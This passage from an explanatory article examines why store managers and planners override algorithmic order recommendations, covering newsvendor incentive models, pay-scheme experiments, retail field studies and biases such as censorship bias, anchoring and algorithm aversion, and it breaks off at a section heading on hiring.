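This is still more than twice what the planners achieved. But Fildes and Goodwin don't recommend such a ban for most companies, because planners sometimes have to raise a forecast for an event the software left out.

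## How do bonuses for sales and penalties for unsold stock distort overrides?

Planners who raise forecasts too far may be optimistic, but even a worker who judges demand perfectly can make an order worse if she earns more by doing so. A shop might pay its manager a bonus for each unit she sells and deduct a penalty for each one left unsold. Her incentives are misaligned if the order that is best for her isn't best for the shop. The newsvendor problem, a standard model of stock ordering, gives the size of the difference between the two orders.

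### The company's best order

A newsvendor must buy his papers in the morning, before he knows how many people will want one. Each paper he is short costs him *b* and each one left over costs him *h*, in the notation of *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024). For a shop, *b* is the selling price minus the purchase cost. *h* is the purchase cost minus whatever the shop can still get for the leftover unit, as in *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023).

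Say he plans to buy *q* papers and considers adding one more. He will sell it only if demand turns out to be greater than *q*. If *F*(*q*) is the probability that demand is no greater than *q*, the extra paper is worth on average

$$b\,[1-F(q)]-h\,F(q)$$

This falls as *q* rises, because each further paper is less likely to sell. He should keep adding papers until it reaches zero, which happens when

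$$F(q^*)=\frac{b}{b+h}$$

The fraction on the right, called the critical ratio, is the optimal probability of meeting all demand. If a part costs £40, sells for £70 and fetches £30 as leftover stock, then *b* is £30, *h* is £10 and the ratio is 0.75. The shop should therefore order enough to meet all demand three times out of four.

### The worker's best order

Now let a manager choose the order. She receives a bonus for each unit sold and pays a penalty for each unit unsold. An extra unit earns her the bonus if it sells and costs her the penalty if it doesn't, so the same reasoning gives

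$$F(q_{\text{worker}})=\frac{\text{bonus}}{\text{bonus}+\text{penalty}}$$

The company's own costs don't affect her order. If two products have the same demand, she will order the same amount of each, even if one earns the company ten times as much per sale. The size of the bonus and penalty doesn't matter either, only their ratio. A bonus of 1p with a penalty of 3p leads to the same order as £1 with £3, although with only pennies at stake she would probably care more about other things, such as what her boss thinks.

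If she gets a bonus for sales and no penalty for unsold stock, the ratio is 1 and she wants to order without limit, though in practice she will stop when the stockroom is full or somebody complains. If she faces only the penalty, the ratio is 0 and her best choice is to order nothing.

In a hypothetical example, demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 30. The company makes £4 on each unit it sells and loses £4 on each unit left over, so its critical ratio is one half and the software recommends ordering 100. The manager gets a £1 bonus for each unit sold and a £3 penalty for each unit left over. Her ratio is one quarter, which corresponds to an order of about 80, or 0.67 standard deviations below the mean.

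The company's expected profit before her pay is £400 minus £4 for each unit by which the order misses demand. An order of 100 misses by 23.9 units on average, which leaves £304. An order of 80 misses by 29.2 units and leaves £283. The smaller order raises her expected pay from £52 to £62 but lowers the company's expected profit by £21. Her override looks the same as that of the employee who cut an order from 100 to 80 because of the roadworks, but the manager has no information that the software lacks.

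### How much she has to know

Suppose she does have private information, and that using it cuts the standard deviation of demand from 30 to *s*. She now has a better estimate of demand, but she still orders 0.67*s* below it. Her average miss is 0.973*s*, while the recommendation's is 0.798 × 30. Her overrides therefore raise profit only if

$$0.973\,s<0.798\times 30\qquad\text{or}\qquad s<24.6$$

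She has to explain about a third of the variance the software can't predict before her overrides raise expected profit. If *s* is 27, she explains 19% of it, and the company still does better to ignore her, even though she knows something the software doesn't. If *s* is 20, her overrides raise expected profit from £304 to £322. With a bonus and penalty of equal size, they would have raised it to £336, so the pay scheme wastes a little under half the value of what she knows.

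The table repeats the calculation for other penalties.

| Bonus and penalty per unit | Order without private information | Company's expected profit | Overrides pay if *s* is below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| £1 and £1 | 100 | £304 | 30.0 |
| £1 and £2 | 87 | £296 | 27.5 |
| £1 and £3 | 80 | £283 | 24.6 |
| £1 and £9 | 62 | £235 | 17.4 |

A small misalignment does little harm, because profit is nearly flat around the best order. At £1 and £2, she under-orders by 13% and the company loses only 3% of its profit.

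Economists study the same trade-off as a problem of delegation. In the 1970s and 1980s, Bengt Holmström treated it as a choice of which decisions to leave to a worker. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises two later contributions. Dessein (2002) argued that delegating a decision is efficient only if the worker's preferences are close enough to the organisation's. Aghion and Tirole (1997) separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. A buyer who signs off thousands of recommended orders without time to check them has formal authority but very little real authority.

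With squared losses, "close enough" has an exact meaning. Let the right decision be μ + *w* + ε, where everyone knows μ, only the worker knows *w*, and nobody knows ε. If the company ignores her and chooses μ, its expected loss is var(*w*) + var(ε). If it lets her decide and she adds a bias of β, so that she chooses μ + *w* + β, the loss is β² + var(ε). Letting her decide is better when

$$\beta^2<\operatorname{var}(w)$$

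A worker who always orders 10 units too few is worth listening to if her private information typically moves demand by more than 10 units. In the shop example, her bias is 0.67*s* and the variance that only she can explain is 900 − *s*², so the threshold for *s* is about 24.9. The exact newsvendor figure was 24.6, so the simple rule works well here.

The company might try to undo her bias by adding 13 units to every order. Once she notices, she will lower her orders by another 13. If the company instead asks her for a demand estimate, and she knows how it will use the estimate, she will lower that too. So a company that can't change her pay may do better to accept a small bias than to correct for it.

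### Stores that did not want the parts

A worker who overrides a model because of private information should raise some orders and lower others. If nearly all her changes go one way, her incentives are one possible reason. Accounting researchers Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole studied stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer, where the same managers made decisions for both company-owned and independent stores, which allowed an unusually good comparison. FM magazine reports that managers overrode the model about equally often for both, but only 7% of their overrides for company-owned stores removed a part that the model had recommended stocking, compared with 37% for independent stores.

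At an override rate of 48%, managers removed the parts in about 18 of every 100 recommended decisions for independent stores, compared with 3 for company stores. The independent owners were more careful with cash, and they saw the model as a ploy to sell them more stock. Managers tended to give in to them, and the retailer lost sales on parts that customers would probably have bought.

The newsvendor rule explains the owners' attitude. Suppose, with invented prices, that the retailer buys a part for £40 and sells it to an independent store for £55. The store then sells it for £70, or gets £30 for it if no customer buys it. For the retailer and the store together, a sale earns £30 and a leftover part loses £10, so they should stock the part if the chance of a sale is above 25%. The owner makes £15 on a sale and loses £25 otherwise, so he wants it only if the chance is above 62.5%. He is also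 right to be suspicious, because if he can't return the part, the retailer makes its £15 as soon as he takes it, even if no customer ever buys it.

Bad overrides made up 38% of all decisions, though, and pressure from owners can't explain most of them. Even if every store had been independent, removals would have made up at most 37% of the 48% of decisions that were overridden, or about 18% of all decisions. So at least 20% of all decisions must have been mistaken additions, where a manager stocked a part that the model had rightly left out. The company stores, where 93% of overrides were additions, may have overstocked for other reasons.

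According to AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), analysts who specialised in planning the product range made worse override decisions than generalists.

### When the software leaves out a cost

Overrides that suit the worker can also suit the company. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar and colleagues, 2010) covered 19,417 product-store combinations at five supermarkets. Managers consistently moved recommended orders from busy days to quieter ones. Head office might well have concluded that they were making their own work easier by holding extra stock.

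The managers were probably right, because the system ignored the cost of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves, as well as the extra sales that come from having products on the shelf. Unpacking and shelving are harder to fit in when the shop is full of customers. How far managers moved orders depended on factors such as shelf space and the size of a case relative to the product's average sales, which are sensible to consider if handling is the concern.

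In newsvendor terms, the software was using the wrong costs, so its orders were not the company's best orders either. Judging the overrides by the software's objective would have counted them all as mistakes. Van Donselaar and colleagues used the managers' behaviour to build a rule that adjusts the recommendations automatically. The rule spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar amount of stock. Once the company adopts such a rule, it no longer needs the overrides, but it would have lost the information behind the rule if it had banned them at the start.

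Software can also rely on old data. At the Liquor Control Board of Ontario (LCBO), a government-owned alcohol chain in Canada, head office sends each store a suggested order for every product. The suggestions use the previous week's data, while store managers can see today's. Aguirregabiria and Guiton (2023), in *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains*, studied 677 days of orders at all 634 stores. Part of the managers' pay depended on their store's sales.

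For five popular drinks, Aguirregabiria and Guiton estimated the costs that would make each manager's orders sensible. A manager who orders small amounts often, for example, behaves as if storage were expensive and ordering cheap. Store size, location and similar factors explained less than half of the variation in these costs. The rest seemed to come from the managers themselves. Without those personal differences, average stock would have fallen from 26.8 days of sales to 22.1, and products would have run out about as rarely as before.

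Taking ordering away from managers would have raised the chain's profit by about 2%, or C$34 million a year. Managers' personal ideas about costs reduced profit, but their up-to-date knowledge of demand made up for nearly all of that loss. Aguirregabiria and Guiton call the 2% an upper bound because they treat all the unexplained differences as mistakes. If some managers knew of real costs, such as an awkward stockroom, the gain would be smaller. Local managers' orders were more profitable than central ones in fewer than a quarter of cases.

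However, this doesn't show the effect of the sales-based pay. The method defines a manager's bias as how far she departs from the norm for a store like hers. If pay led every manager to hold too much stock, the model would count the excess as part of the stores' true costs. Researchers would need accounting data on costs or a change in pay to detect it.

### Changing the pay

DeHoratius and Raman (2007), in *Store manager incentive design and retail performance*, studied a change of this kind at Tweeter, an American electronics retailer. The new plan changed the weight of sales relative to shrinkage (stock lost to theft, damage or error). Managers then put less effort into preventing shrinkage and more into selling. Shrinkage and sales both rose, and DeHoratius and Raman associate the change with a profit improvement equal to 4.2% of sales. Managers had apparently been guarding the stock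 too carefully. The study involved no algorithm, and the company didn't randomise the change, but the results do show that managers respond to the balance between two rewards as the newsvendor model assumes.

The obvious remedy is to pay the manager a share of profit. If she receives 5% of every gain and bears 5% of every loss, her ratio is 0.05*b*/(0.05*b* + 0.05*h*), which equals the company's. The order that is best for her is then also best for the company, as long as the profit figure includes all the costs her orders affect.

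In *Information, Incentives, and Attention*, Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang (2023) tested a bonus like this at a German discount supermarket chain, where a computer recommends order quantities and store managers can overwrite them. The chain had judged managers mainly on sales. It also hadn't told them the profit margins on individual products, for fear that competitors would find out. Without the margins, a manager who wanted to place the most profitable order could not have worked out the critical ratio.

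Between April and June 2017, the researchers randomised 362 stores by district into four groups. Managers in one group earned 5 cents for each euro of store profit (gross margin minus staff costs and stock losses) above 80% of the planned figure. A second group received no bonus but could scan any product to see its approximate margin on a scale from 1 to 5, and could watch a short video about profit. A third group received both the bonus and the information, and the fourth received neither.

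The bonus raised profit by €836 to €1,007 per store per month, depending on the statistical model, and the information raised it by €1,085 to €1,170. Together they raised it by about €1,440, less than the sum of their separate effects. Manthei and colleagues think each mainly drew managers' attention to profit, so using both was partly redundant. The average bonus payment over the three months was €952, roughly a third of the profit the bonus brought in, while the information cost almost nothing.

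Better orders may have contributed little to these gains. About half of the bonus's effect in the first month came from lower staff costs, and those cuts seem to have hurt the stores later. The bonus's estimated effect shrank from month to month, although the decline wasn't statistically significant. All the managers could override orders throughout the trial, so it can't show whether the bonus made their overrides better.

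The result also didn't repeat at 224 of the chain's stores in another region, where every manager received the margin information. *Talking about Performance or Paying for it?* (2021), by the same researchers, reports that a profit bonus had no significant effect there. Regular meetings in which managers told their supervisors what they were doing to raise profit increased it by about 7%, but adding the bonus to the meetings eliminated this gain. About 60% of managers with a bonus never mentioned a problem in any meeting, compared with 22% of those without one. Bonuses might therefore keep a company from learning about roadworks or a flaw in its ordering software.

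Broader profit measures can weaken incentives too. *Managerial Incentives, Operational Decisions, and Firm Outcomes* examines 75 department stores that made managers' pay depend more on company-wide goals. Store performance got worse, mainly because managers made less effort. They forecast sales less accurately and adjusted staffing less well when new information about demand arrived. One manager has so little influence on a whole chain's results that tying her pay to them gives her almost no incentive to work harder.

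A good override takes effort. If an override adds €20 to profit, a manager with a 5% share earns €1 and may not think that worth ten minutes of checking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a model in which people accept an AI's advice even when their own judgement would be more accurate, because the gain is too small to justify the effort of thinking. It proposes a bonus for decisions that people make independently. For stock orders, this could easily backfire by giving managers a reason to change recommendations they agree with.

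In laboratory experiments, *The Behavioral Promise and Pitfalls in Compensating Store Managers* compared a share of profit with a bonus for reaching a target. Participants playing store managers were more willing to work hard for the target bonus, but under it they were also more likely to place an extremely low order to punish the firm when they thought its offer was unfair.

### Who should own the unsold stock?

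If a store is independent, the retailer can't change the owner's salary. FM magazine suggests selling on consignment, where the retailer owns the part until a customer buys it. In the earlier example, the owner would still make £15 on each sale but would no longer lose £25 on a part that didn't sell, so he would have no reason to press managers to remove it.

Consignment by itself would reduce his penalty to zero, and under the newsvendor rule he should then want unlimited stock, but shelf space limits what he can hold. The retailer sells nearly half a million different parts and an average store holds about 25,000, so every slow part on the shelf takes the place of a better one. Consignment should therefore work quite well for deciding which parts to carry, but less well for deciding how many of each to hold if the parts are small. The retailer would also have to pay for all the stock and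 keep stores from losing or damaging parts that no longer belong to them.

Zara's managers concentrated on clearing stock even though their bonuses rose with revenue, which suggests that better financial terms may achieve less than expected. Aligned pay also can't correct managers' mistakes about demand. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, for instance, studies supermarket managers whose cuts to recommended orders caused some of their own shortages.

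### Paying for an honest forecast

A company can also let the software set the order and pay the worker to reveal what she knows. But if a salesperson's forecast also sets her sales target, she will forecast as little as possible, because a low target is easier to beat (Chen, 2005, *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*).

The best-known solution is a scheme that Gonik described in 1978 and that IBM used in Brazil. The salesperson submits a forecast, and her pay depends on both the forecast and her actual sales. Suppose she earns £2 for each unit she forecasts, plus £1 for each unit she sells beyond the forecast, minus £3 for each unit she falls short. If she sells 110 units, her pay is:

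| Forecast | Calculation | Pay |
|---:|---|---:|
| 90 | £180 + £20 | £200 |
| 110 | £220 | £220 |
| 130 | £260 − £60 | £200 |

She does best if her forecast is right. She also always gains by selling more, whatever she forecast, so the scheme doesn't discourage effort.

Her choice of forecast is itself a newsvendor problem. Raising it by one unit gains her £1 if sales turn out higher and costs her £1 if they don't, so she should choose the figure that sales are equally likely to exceed or fall below. The company can change the rates to get a different figure. If the shortfall charge were £5 instead of £3, one more unit would gain her £1 or cost her £3, and she would give a forecast that sales have only a 25% chance of falling below. The £1 bonus and £3 penalty in the shop example had the same effect by accident.

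Chen compares Gonik's scheme with a menu of contracts. Suppose a salesperson can choose between £200 plus £1 per unit and £80 plus £2 per unit. The two pay the same at 120 units. If she privately expects to sell 100, she earns more from the first (£300 against £280), and if she expects to sell 150, she earns more from the second (£380 against £350). The company can therefore infer from her choice which market she is in before it decides how much to produce. The menu beat Gonik's scheme in Chen's numerical tests, apparently because Gonik's scheme couldn't get salespeople to put in different amounts of effort in strong and weak markets.

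These calculations assume that the company can observe demand. In Chen's model it can, because the company meets any excess demand with an emergency production run. But a shop that sells out usually can't tell how much more it would have sold. If a manager forecasts 110 and the shop stocks and sells only 100, Gonik's scheme would penalize her for the missing 10 even if demand was 110.

*Incentive Design for Operations-Marketing Multitasking* (Dai, Ke and Ryan, 2020) looks for the best pay plan for a manager who has to attract customers and look after the stock. If her store sells 80 units and has none left, demand may have been much higher than 80. If it sells 80 and has 15 left, demand was exactly 80, which suggests that she didn't try very hard to attract customers. The best plan can therefore pay her a bonus when the shelves are empty and withhold it when she has sold the same amount but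 looked after the stock better, which gives her a reason to hide the 15 units. Even a rough record of unmet demand, such as a waiting list, is enough to design a plan without this problem.

### The missing experiment

Research on pay and research on overrides hardly overlap. DeHoratius and Raman studied pay without an algorithm, and so did the laboratory experiments on store managers. Chen and Dai and colleagues analysed contracts using mathematical models with no algorithm to override. The car-parts, supermarket and LCBO studies involved recommendations but did not randomise managers' pay. The German trials randomised pay but let every manager overwrite orders. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* randomised whether merchants' changes counted but did not vary their pay.

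The closest thing to a combined test comes from public procurement in Pakistan, again without an algorithm. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) varied both financial incentives and authority among 600 officers who buy supplies for the government of Punjab. Giving officers more autonomy, with no change in pay, cut the prices they paid by 9% without lowering quality. The size of the gain depended on how badly the alternative worked. It was larger where the official who had previously approved the officers' purchases tended to delay until the end of the financial year.

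None of these studies randomised both pay and the right to override an algorithm. A retailer with a few hundred stores could do so by randomly assigning them to the four combinations of sales-based or profit-based pay for managers and binding or optional orders from the software. If misaligned pay makes overrides worse, switching to profit-based pay should improve orders in the stores where managers can change them. The switch could also raise profit in stores with binding orders, through harder work or lower staff costs, so the extra rise in profit where orders are optional would measure how much the overrides had improved.

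## Why do overrides go wrong even when pay is aligned with profit?

A worker whose pay rises with the company's profit can still misread the evidence. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines staff who ordered packaged meat and ready-made meals at an upmarket European supermarket chain. They earned a fixed salary and a bonus that depended on their store's annual profit, so they had no personal reason to order too much or too little. But the bonus probably gave them little reason to think hard about any single order, because one product barely affects a store's annual profit.

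Software proposed each order, and the person responsible for that group of products could change it. Staff cut proposed orders more often when the product had run out in the past week (410 of 1,982, or 20.7%) than when it hadn't (1,370 of 9,361, or 14.6%). They also raised orders less often after a stockout, 3.5% of the time compared with 6.1% otherwise. This is odd, because a product that has just sold out would seem to need a larger order.

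### Mistaking sales for demand

Bengü Özdemir and Antti Tenhiälä, who ran the study, attribute this to censorship bias, the mistake of treating recorded sales as total demand. Once a shelf is empty, the till can't record the customers who leave without buying.

Suppose customers want five lasagnes a day and each delivery has to last four days. The last delivery contained only 15, so the shelf was empty after three days. The software calculates that 15 in three days is five a day and proposes ordering 24, which covers the next four days plus a safety margin of four. The employee sees that the shop sold 15 last time, thinks 24 is far too many, and orders 17.

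Those 17 run out during the fourth day. The till records 17 sales, and the employee concludes that her cut was about right, since the shop sold everything and threw nothing away. If she orders 17 again, she will get the same result, because the shop can't sell more than it has. She can't discover her mistake from the sales total alone, but she could by checking when the shelf became empty.

Products that run out differ from other products in many ways, so Özdemir and Tenhiälä used a statistical model that accounted for factors such as proposal size, price and weather. They estimate that a recent stockout made a cut 1.9 percentage points more likely, compared with an average rate of 8.6%. Both figures cover all 20,787 decisions, including many where the software proposed no order, so there was nothing to cut. This is partly why the effect is smaller than the six-point gap in the raw figures.

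When staff cut an order after a recent stockout, the product had an estimated 37% chance of running out again before the next delivery could arrive. After other cuts, the chance was 15%. The bias doesn't account for the whole difference, because a product that has just run out is more likely to do so again whatever anyone orders. In another model, from Özdemir and Tenhiälä's *Online Supplement to Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, a recent stockout raised the chance of another by 6.5 points when staff left the order alone and by 22.2 points when they cut it. This suggests around 16 points of the increase came from something specific to the cuts.

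The timing also fits the explanation. Staff were no more likely to cut an order if the product had run out only in the last day or two. Özdemir and Tenhiälä think staff still remembered the empty shelf. A few days later, they may have had only the sales figure to judge by. If staff had thought that the software overreacts to stockouts, they would presumably have cut orders straight away.

The study covers thousands of orders but at most six people, not counting stand-ins, because each of the three stores had one designated person for each of the two product groups. It is good evidence that experienced staff can make this mistake when their own store's money is at stake, but weaker evidence of how many do.

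### Sticking to the usual order

The employee might also cut the lasagne order because she normally orders about 16. This is anchoring, which means starting from a familiar number and not moving far enough from it. It can affect an order even when nothing has run out. For example, if the software proposes 30 packs of burgers before a sunny weekend and she usually orders 20, she may settle on 24.

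Anchoring and censorship bias are hard to tell apart because a stockout makes the software raise its next proposal. Staff who cut that proposal could be reacting to the low sales figure (censorship bias) or to the unusually large order (anchoring). To separate the two, Özdemir and Tenhiälä compared each proposal with the store's average order for that product over the previous week. Staff were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to cut a proposal of twice the usual size than one of the usual size.

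Özdemir and Tenhiälä conclude that anchoring predicts cuts better than censorship bias does, but the comparison depends on how unusual the proposal is. They estimate that a proposal about 54% above the usual order has the same effect as a recent stockout, while one only slightly above the usual order has a much smaller effect. Anchoring also seems to have done less harm, since the estimated chance of running out after a cut was similar whether the original proposal had been unusually large or unusually small.

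### What if the software had refused the suspect cuts?

A store has no record of what an employee is thinking, but it has a record of which products ran out last week. Özdemir and Tenhiälä therefore simulated a rule that rejects a cut if the product has run out in the past seven days and allows all other changes. They used records from two more of the chain's stores, collected a year later. Staff there had made 842 cuts, and the product ran out after 154 of them. For comparison, the researchers simulated two other rules, one blocking every cut smaller than the average of eight units and the other blocking every cut larger than that.

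| Cuts blocked | Number | Share that led to a stockout | Profit from extra sales | Stock-holding costs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small cuts | 549 | 20% | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Large cuts | 293 | 15% | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Cuts after a recent stockout | 128 | 40% | +1.05% | +1.02% |

The last two columns measure different things, so subtracting them requires a common unit. On average, the profit on a unit was 4.14 times the cost of holding it. Measured in holding costs, blocking small cuts therefore gained 0.60 × 4.14 ≈ 2.5 and cost 4.1, a net loss. Blocking large cuts gained about 5.5 and cost 3.6. Blocking cuts after a stockout gained about 4.3 and cost only 1.0, so it had the largest net gain even though it interfered least.

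At these stores, most small cuts saved some stock without emptying the shelf. Research on forecasts might have suggested blocking these cuts, because small changes often make forecasts less accurate.

The simulation may overstate the rule's benefit. It assumes that staff wouldn't change their behaviour, but an employee who knows she can't cut an order after a stockout might cut it more heavily a week later. It also counts every stockout after a blocked cut as one the rule would have prevented, although the full order might have run out too. Of the 128 blocked cuts, 77 didn't lead to a stockout, and in some of those cases the employee may have known something useful, such as that a nearby office was about to close for the holidays.

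On the other hand, Özdemir and Tenhiälä counted only the profit on lost sales. A customer who finds an empty shelf may also start shopping elsewhere, though she may equally buy a different ready meal and not mind.

### When an instruction is hard to carry out

Workers may also override a recommendation because it is awkward to follow. At Alibaba's warehouses, software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. It is designed to fill each box, which saves cardboard but may leave packers with little room to fit the items in.

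Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages. Imdahl (2023) reports in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* that about three-quarters of these changes were to a larger box, and that packing took 50% longer. The 50% probably overstates how much time switching adds, because packers are likely to switch on packages that would have taken longer anyway.

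Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons workers depart from an algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and finds a better solution. She may see, for instance, that a coat will squash into a smaller box. In a complexity deviation, she dislikes the instruction, can't carry it out exactly, or chooses not to.

The direction of the change is a rough way to tell them apart. As Özdemir and Tenhiälä note, Sun and colleagues interpret a switch to a smaller box as informed. A switch to a larger one more often means that the packer couldn't make everything fit, or didn't want to spend time trying. But a packer who chooses a larger box because a vase needs padding is also using information.

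The researchers changed the instructions rather than telling packers to follow them more closely. Their new algorithm predicts which packages a packer is likely to move to a larger box and assigns those packages a larger box from the start, so the packer doesn't waste time on the small box first. In a two-week experiment in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, Sun and colleagues randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that Alibaba could save more than $2.6 million a year.

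This is strong evidence that the new instructions worked better, but it doesn't prove why each packer had been switching boxes. Packers still switched boxes for almost a quarter of the targeted packages, so the software either assigned boxes that were still too small or didn't account for some of the packers' reasons for switching.

### Losing confidence after a mistake

Some people override an algorithm because they have seen it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this algorithm aversion. In their experiments, participants predicted outcomes such as how well business students would do, and some first saw how a statistical model performed. Participants then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's predictions or on a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if its mistakes had been smaller than the person's.

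This is an error because every forecaster makes mistakes, and the choice should depend on whose are smaller on average. Suppose a stock planner's own forecasts miss by an average of 15 units and the software's miss by 10. One week the software misses by 40, and she goes back to forecasting by hand. Her forecasts then miss by an average of five more units a week than the software's would have. One bad week is some evidence against the software, but it is weak evidence if she has already seen it forecast well for a year.

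People don't always react this way. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They cite experiments in which people agreed with an argument more readily when they thought it came from a computer system rather than a person, even after seeing the system make a mistake. Professionals may be harder to persuade, since the supermarket study notes that Logg and colleagues found practitioners more reluctant than students. *Discretion in the Loop* cites a study by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied on an algorithm more when it was better than people on average and when they had to decide quickly.

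Expectations also seem to matter. John Aloysius, who worked on the study by McKinley and colleagues, thinks managers react more strongly to errors by systems labelled "AI" because they expect more of systems that they know use a lot of data and complex methods, so they are more disappointed when one fails.

The study's two laboratory experiments are better evidence than its field data that the label itself matters, because they could hold performance constant. The 575,000 field observations come from a retailer that was replacing its traditional forecasting model with an AI system, so its planners saw a new label and new forecasts at the same time. The field data are more useful for showing that planners in a real company respond to how well their system performs.

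A stronger reaction to an error can sometimes improve the forecast. Suppose two systems both forecast 10 units too high every week, and planners take 6 off the traditional model's forecasts and 9 off the AI's. The planners using the AI end up closer to true demand. But if each system was 10 too high only once, because of a thunderstorm, the best correction for next week is zero, and the planners using the AI make their forecast worse by a larger amount. The label "AI" or "traditional" doesn't show whether an error will recur, so planners who correct the same error differently because of the label must be correcting at least one system by the wrong amount.

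Rebekah Brau, another of the researchers, warns that a new AI system can disrupt planning that companies have usually adjusted over time until it works reasonably well. Stock levels may then swing up and down, which tends to raise costs and leave more shelves empty.

A planner who ignores good recommendations may trust the software but overrate her own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tried to separate these causes in a study of fact-checking, and found that people responded too little to AI predictions mainly because they were overconfident about their own information, and less because they underestimated the AI. If the same is true of planners, showing them how often they have been wrong may achieve more than showing them how accurate the software is.

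### Giving every case the same weight

A planner can trust the software about the right amount on average, yet too much in some cases and too little in others. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong observed people doing this by averaging their own estimate with the algorithm's at much the same weight every time. They call this habit naive advice-weighting.

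Suppose an employee forecasts demand for two products and always averages her own estimate with the software's. She knows that roadworks will reduce sales of the first product, but her estimate for the second is just a guess.

| | Software | Her estimate | Halfway between | True demand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Product affected by roadworks | 100 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Ordinary product | 100 | 120 | 110 | 100 |

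Her forecasts miss by 20 and 10 units, so her mean squared error is (400 + 100)/2 = 250. She could have got both right by using her own estimate for the first product and the software's for the second.

Choosing a better fixed weight doesn't solve the problem. If she gives her own estimate a weight of *w*, the mean squared error is

$$\frac{[40(1-w)]^2+(20w)^2}{2}$$

This is lowest when *w* is 0.8. Her forecasts are then 68 and 116, and the mean squared error is still 160.

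Going halfway at least beats the software in this example, because the software's mean squared error is 800. But she would normally have private information about far fewer than half of her products. If the roadworks affect only one product in 20, the software's mean squared error is 1,600/20 = 80, while hers is

$$\frac{1\times 400+19\times 100}{20}=115$$

Her information about the roadworks is as good as before, but she now makes the forecasts worse overall because she also adjusts the 19 forecasts she knows nothing about.

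In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which information the algorithm used, but not how it used it. This reduced prediction error by 25%. Knowing what the algorithm uses plausibly helps people judge when to override it. If the employee knows that the software has no data on road closures, she can tell that her news about the roadworks is worth acting on. If she learns that it already uses the weather forecast, she has less reason to correct for rain, which would count the same evidence twice.

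In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm. That reduced error by 34%. In the example, the employee would ask how much the roadworks will reduce sales instead of how many units she expects to sell. Her answer would be 40 units for the first product and none for the second, which gives the right forecast for both.

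Participants in these experiments had a clear task and could presumably see that the algorithm lacked some information. A planner with thousands of products has to work out for herself which news isn't already in the algorithm's data, so she may find the same advice harder to apply.

### Telling the causes apart

A cut from 24 to 17 could come from any of these mistakes or from good private information. A company can learn more by looking at when people make changes, because each cause should produce a different pattern.

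| Cause | Where changes should be most common |
|---|---|
| Mistaking sales for demand | After a stockout, even if the proposal is no larger than usual |
| Anchoring | Where the proposal is far above or below the usual order |
| Complexity | On instructions that are difficult or slow to carry out |
| Algorithm aversion | After the software makes a visible mistake |
| Naive weighting | Wherever the person's own estimate differs from the software's, and by a similar share of the difference each time |
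| Private information | Before events that the software doesn't know about |

Order records alone aren't enough to tell all of these explanations apart. For example, anchoring and naive weighting both lead to a final order between the software's figure and another number, which is the usual order under anchoring and the employee's own estimate under naive weighting. To tell which is happening, the company would have to ask the employee for her estimate before showing her the recommendation, at least for a sample of products.

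It could also withhold the recommendation from her at random. Amin and colleagues point out that useful information can never make an ideal decision-maker worse off on average, since she could always ignore it. So if she does worse when she sees the software's forecast, part of the problem must be how she combines it with what she already knows. This test would show that she doesn't merely lack information, but it wouldn't identify her exact mistake.

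Some apparent mistakes may be sensible corrections. After a stockout, software has to estimate how many sales the shop lost, and its estimate might be too high. Özdemir and Tenhiälä didn't have access to the supermarket's algorithm, so they made their own sales forecasts and compared them with its proposals. Staff were somewhat more likely to cut proposals that were high relative to these forecasts, so some cuts may have been reactions to real errors. But accounting for these differences hardly changed the estimated effect of a recent stockout. The researchers' forecasts were also slightly higher than the proposals on average, which is some evidence that the software wasn't generally ordering too much.

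A change can also look biased because the software leaves out a cost, such as the unpacking work that probably led other supermarket managers to move orders to quieter days. Özdemir and Tenhiälä found signs of this too, as the chance of a cut depended on the delivery day and was lowest for Mondays. This pattern didn't explain away the stockout effect either. The chance of a cut also didn't rise significantly when staff had just thrown out spoiled stock, so they don't seem to have been overreacting to waste.

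Alibaba's packers may also have been responding to an omitted cost, their own time. If a small box takes an extra minute to pack, a larger one may be cheaper overall, even though it uses more cardboard. Software designed to fill every box doesn't account for that minute, and the company must put a price on it before it can judge whether the packer was wrong to switch.

The same problem affects the supermarket simulation. Its holding costs reflect what a product costs and how likely it is to spoil, but not the work of shelving it. If staff cut some orders because nobody would be free to unpack them, blocking those cuts would cost more than the simulation suggests. The chain could check this by comparing how often the rule blocks cuts to orders due on busy and quiet delivery days, and how staff hours change when it does.

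## Do judges, recruiters and doctors also lose accuracy by overriding?

In the main studies of hiring and bail, people who overrode an algorithm made less accurate decisions on average, although some judges did better than the algorithm. These studies are harder to do than retail studies because no one can observe how a rejected applicant would have performed or whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial.

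### Hiring against a test

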